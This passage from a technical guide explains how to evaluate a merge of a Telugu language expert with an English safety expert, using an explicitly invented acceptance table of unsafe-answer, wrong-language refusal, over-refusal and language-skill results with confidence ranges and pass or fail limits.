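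To test language ability, the developer should choose exams on which the language expert clearly beats the base model. Hawkins and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Their tuned models' perplexity on English text showed no sign of damage, while perplexity on Irish text changed greatly after Irish tuning. But perplexity does not measure whether an answer is useful, so native speakers should also compare written answers from the merged model and the language expert without knowing which model wrote which.

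### An acceptance table for a Telugu merge

The example below and all its figures are invented. A developer has merged a Telugu expert with an English safety expert. The test uses 600 harmful prompts in each of three languages, one of them Kannada, which none of the training covered. It also uses 400 harmless Telugu prompts, 900 reading questions and 200 writing tasks. Telugu speakers have edited the prompts and checked the judge.

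The merge passes a test if its whole 95% range is within the limit and fails if the whole range is outside it. If the range crosses the limit, the result is undecided.

| Invented result | Base | Telugu expert | Safety expert | Mixed data | Merged (95% range) | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, Telugu | 31% | 43% | 6% | 11% | 7% (5–9%) | At most 10% | Pass |
| Unsafe answers, English | 3% | 6% | 1% | 2% | 2% (1–3%) | At most 5% | Pass |
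| Unsafe answers, Kannada | 29% | 34% | 11% | 15% | 13% (10–16%) | At most 20% | Pass |
| Incoherent or off-topic, harmful Telugu prompts | 9% | 3% | 10% | 4% | 5% (3–7%) | At most 8% | Pass |
| Telugu prompts refused in Telugu, share of refusals | 88% | 96% | 71% | 93% | 84% (81–87%) | At least 95% | Fail |
| Harmless Telugu prompts refused | 4% | 3% | 13% | 7% | 8% (5–11%) | At most 10% | Undecided |
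| Telugu reading questions correct | 47% | 56% | 46% | 55% | 54% (51–57%) | At least 50% | Pass |
| Telugu writing rated acceptable | 58% | 85% | 57% | 83% | 81% (76–86%) | At least 75% | Pass |

The developer should not release this merge yet, because about one refusal in six is in the wrong language. Taking more of the top layers from the Telugu expert, or adding some Telugu refusals to that expert's training, might fix this. The developer should also measure over-refusal on more prompts. If the rate stayed at 8% on 1,000 prompts, the upper end of the range would fall to 9.7% and the merge would pass. Any revised merge should be tested on new prompts, since the developer has now used these to decide what to change.
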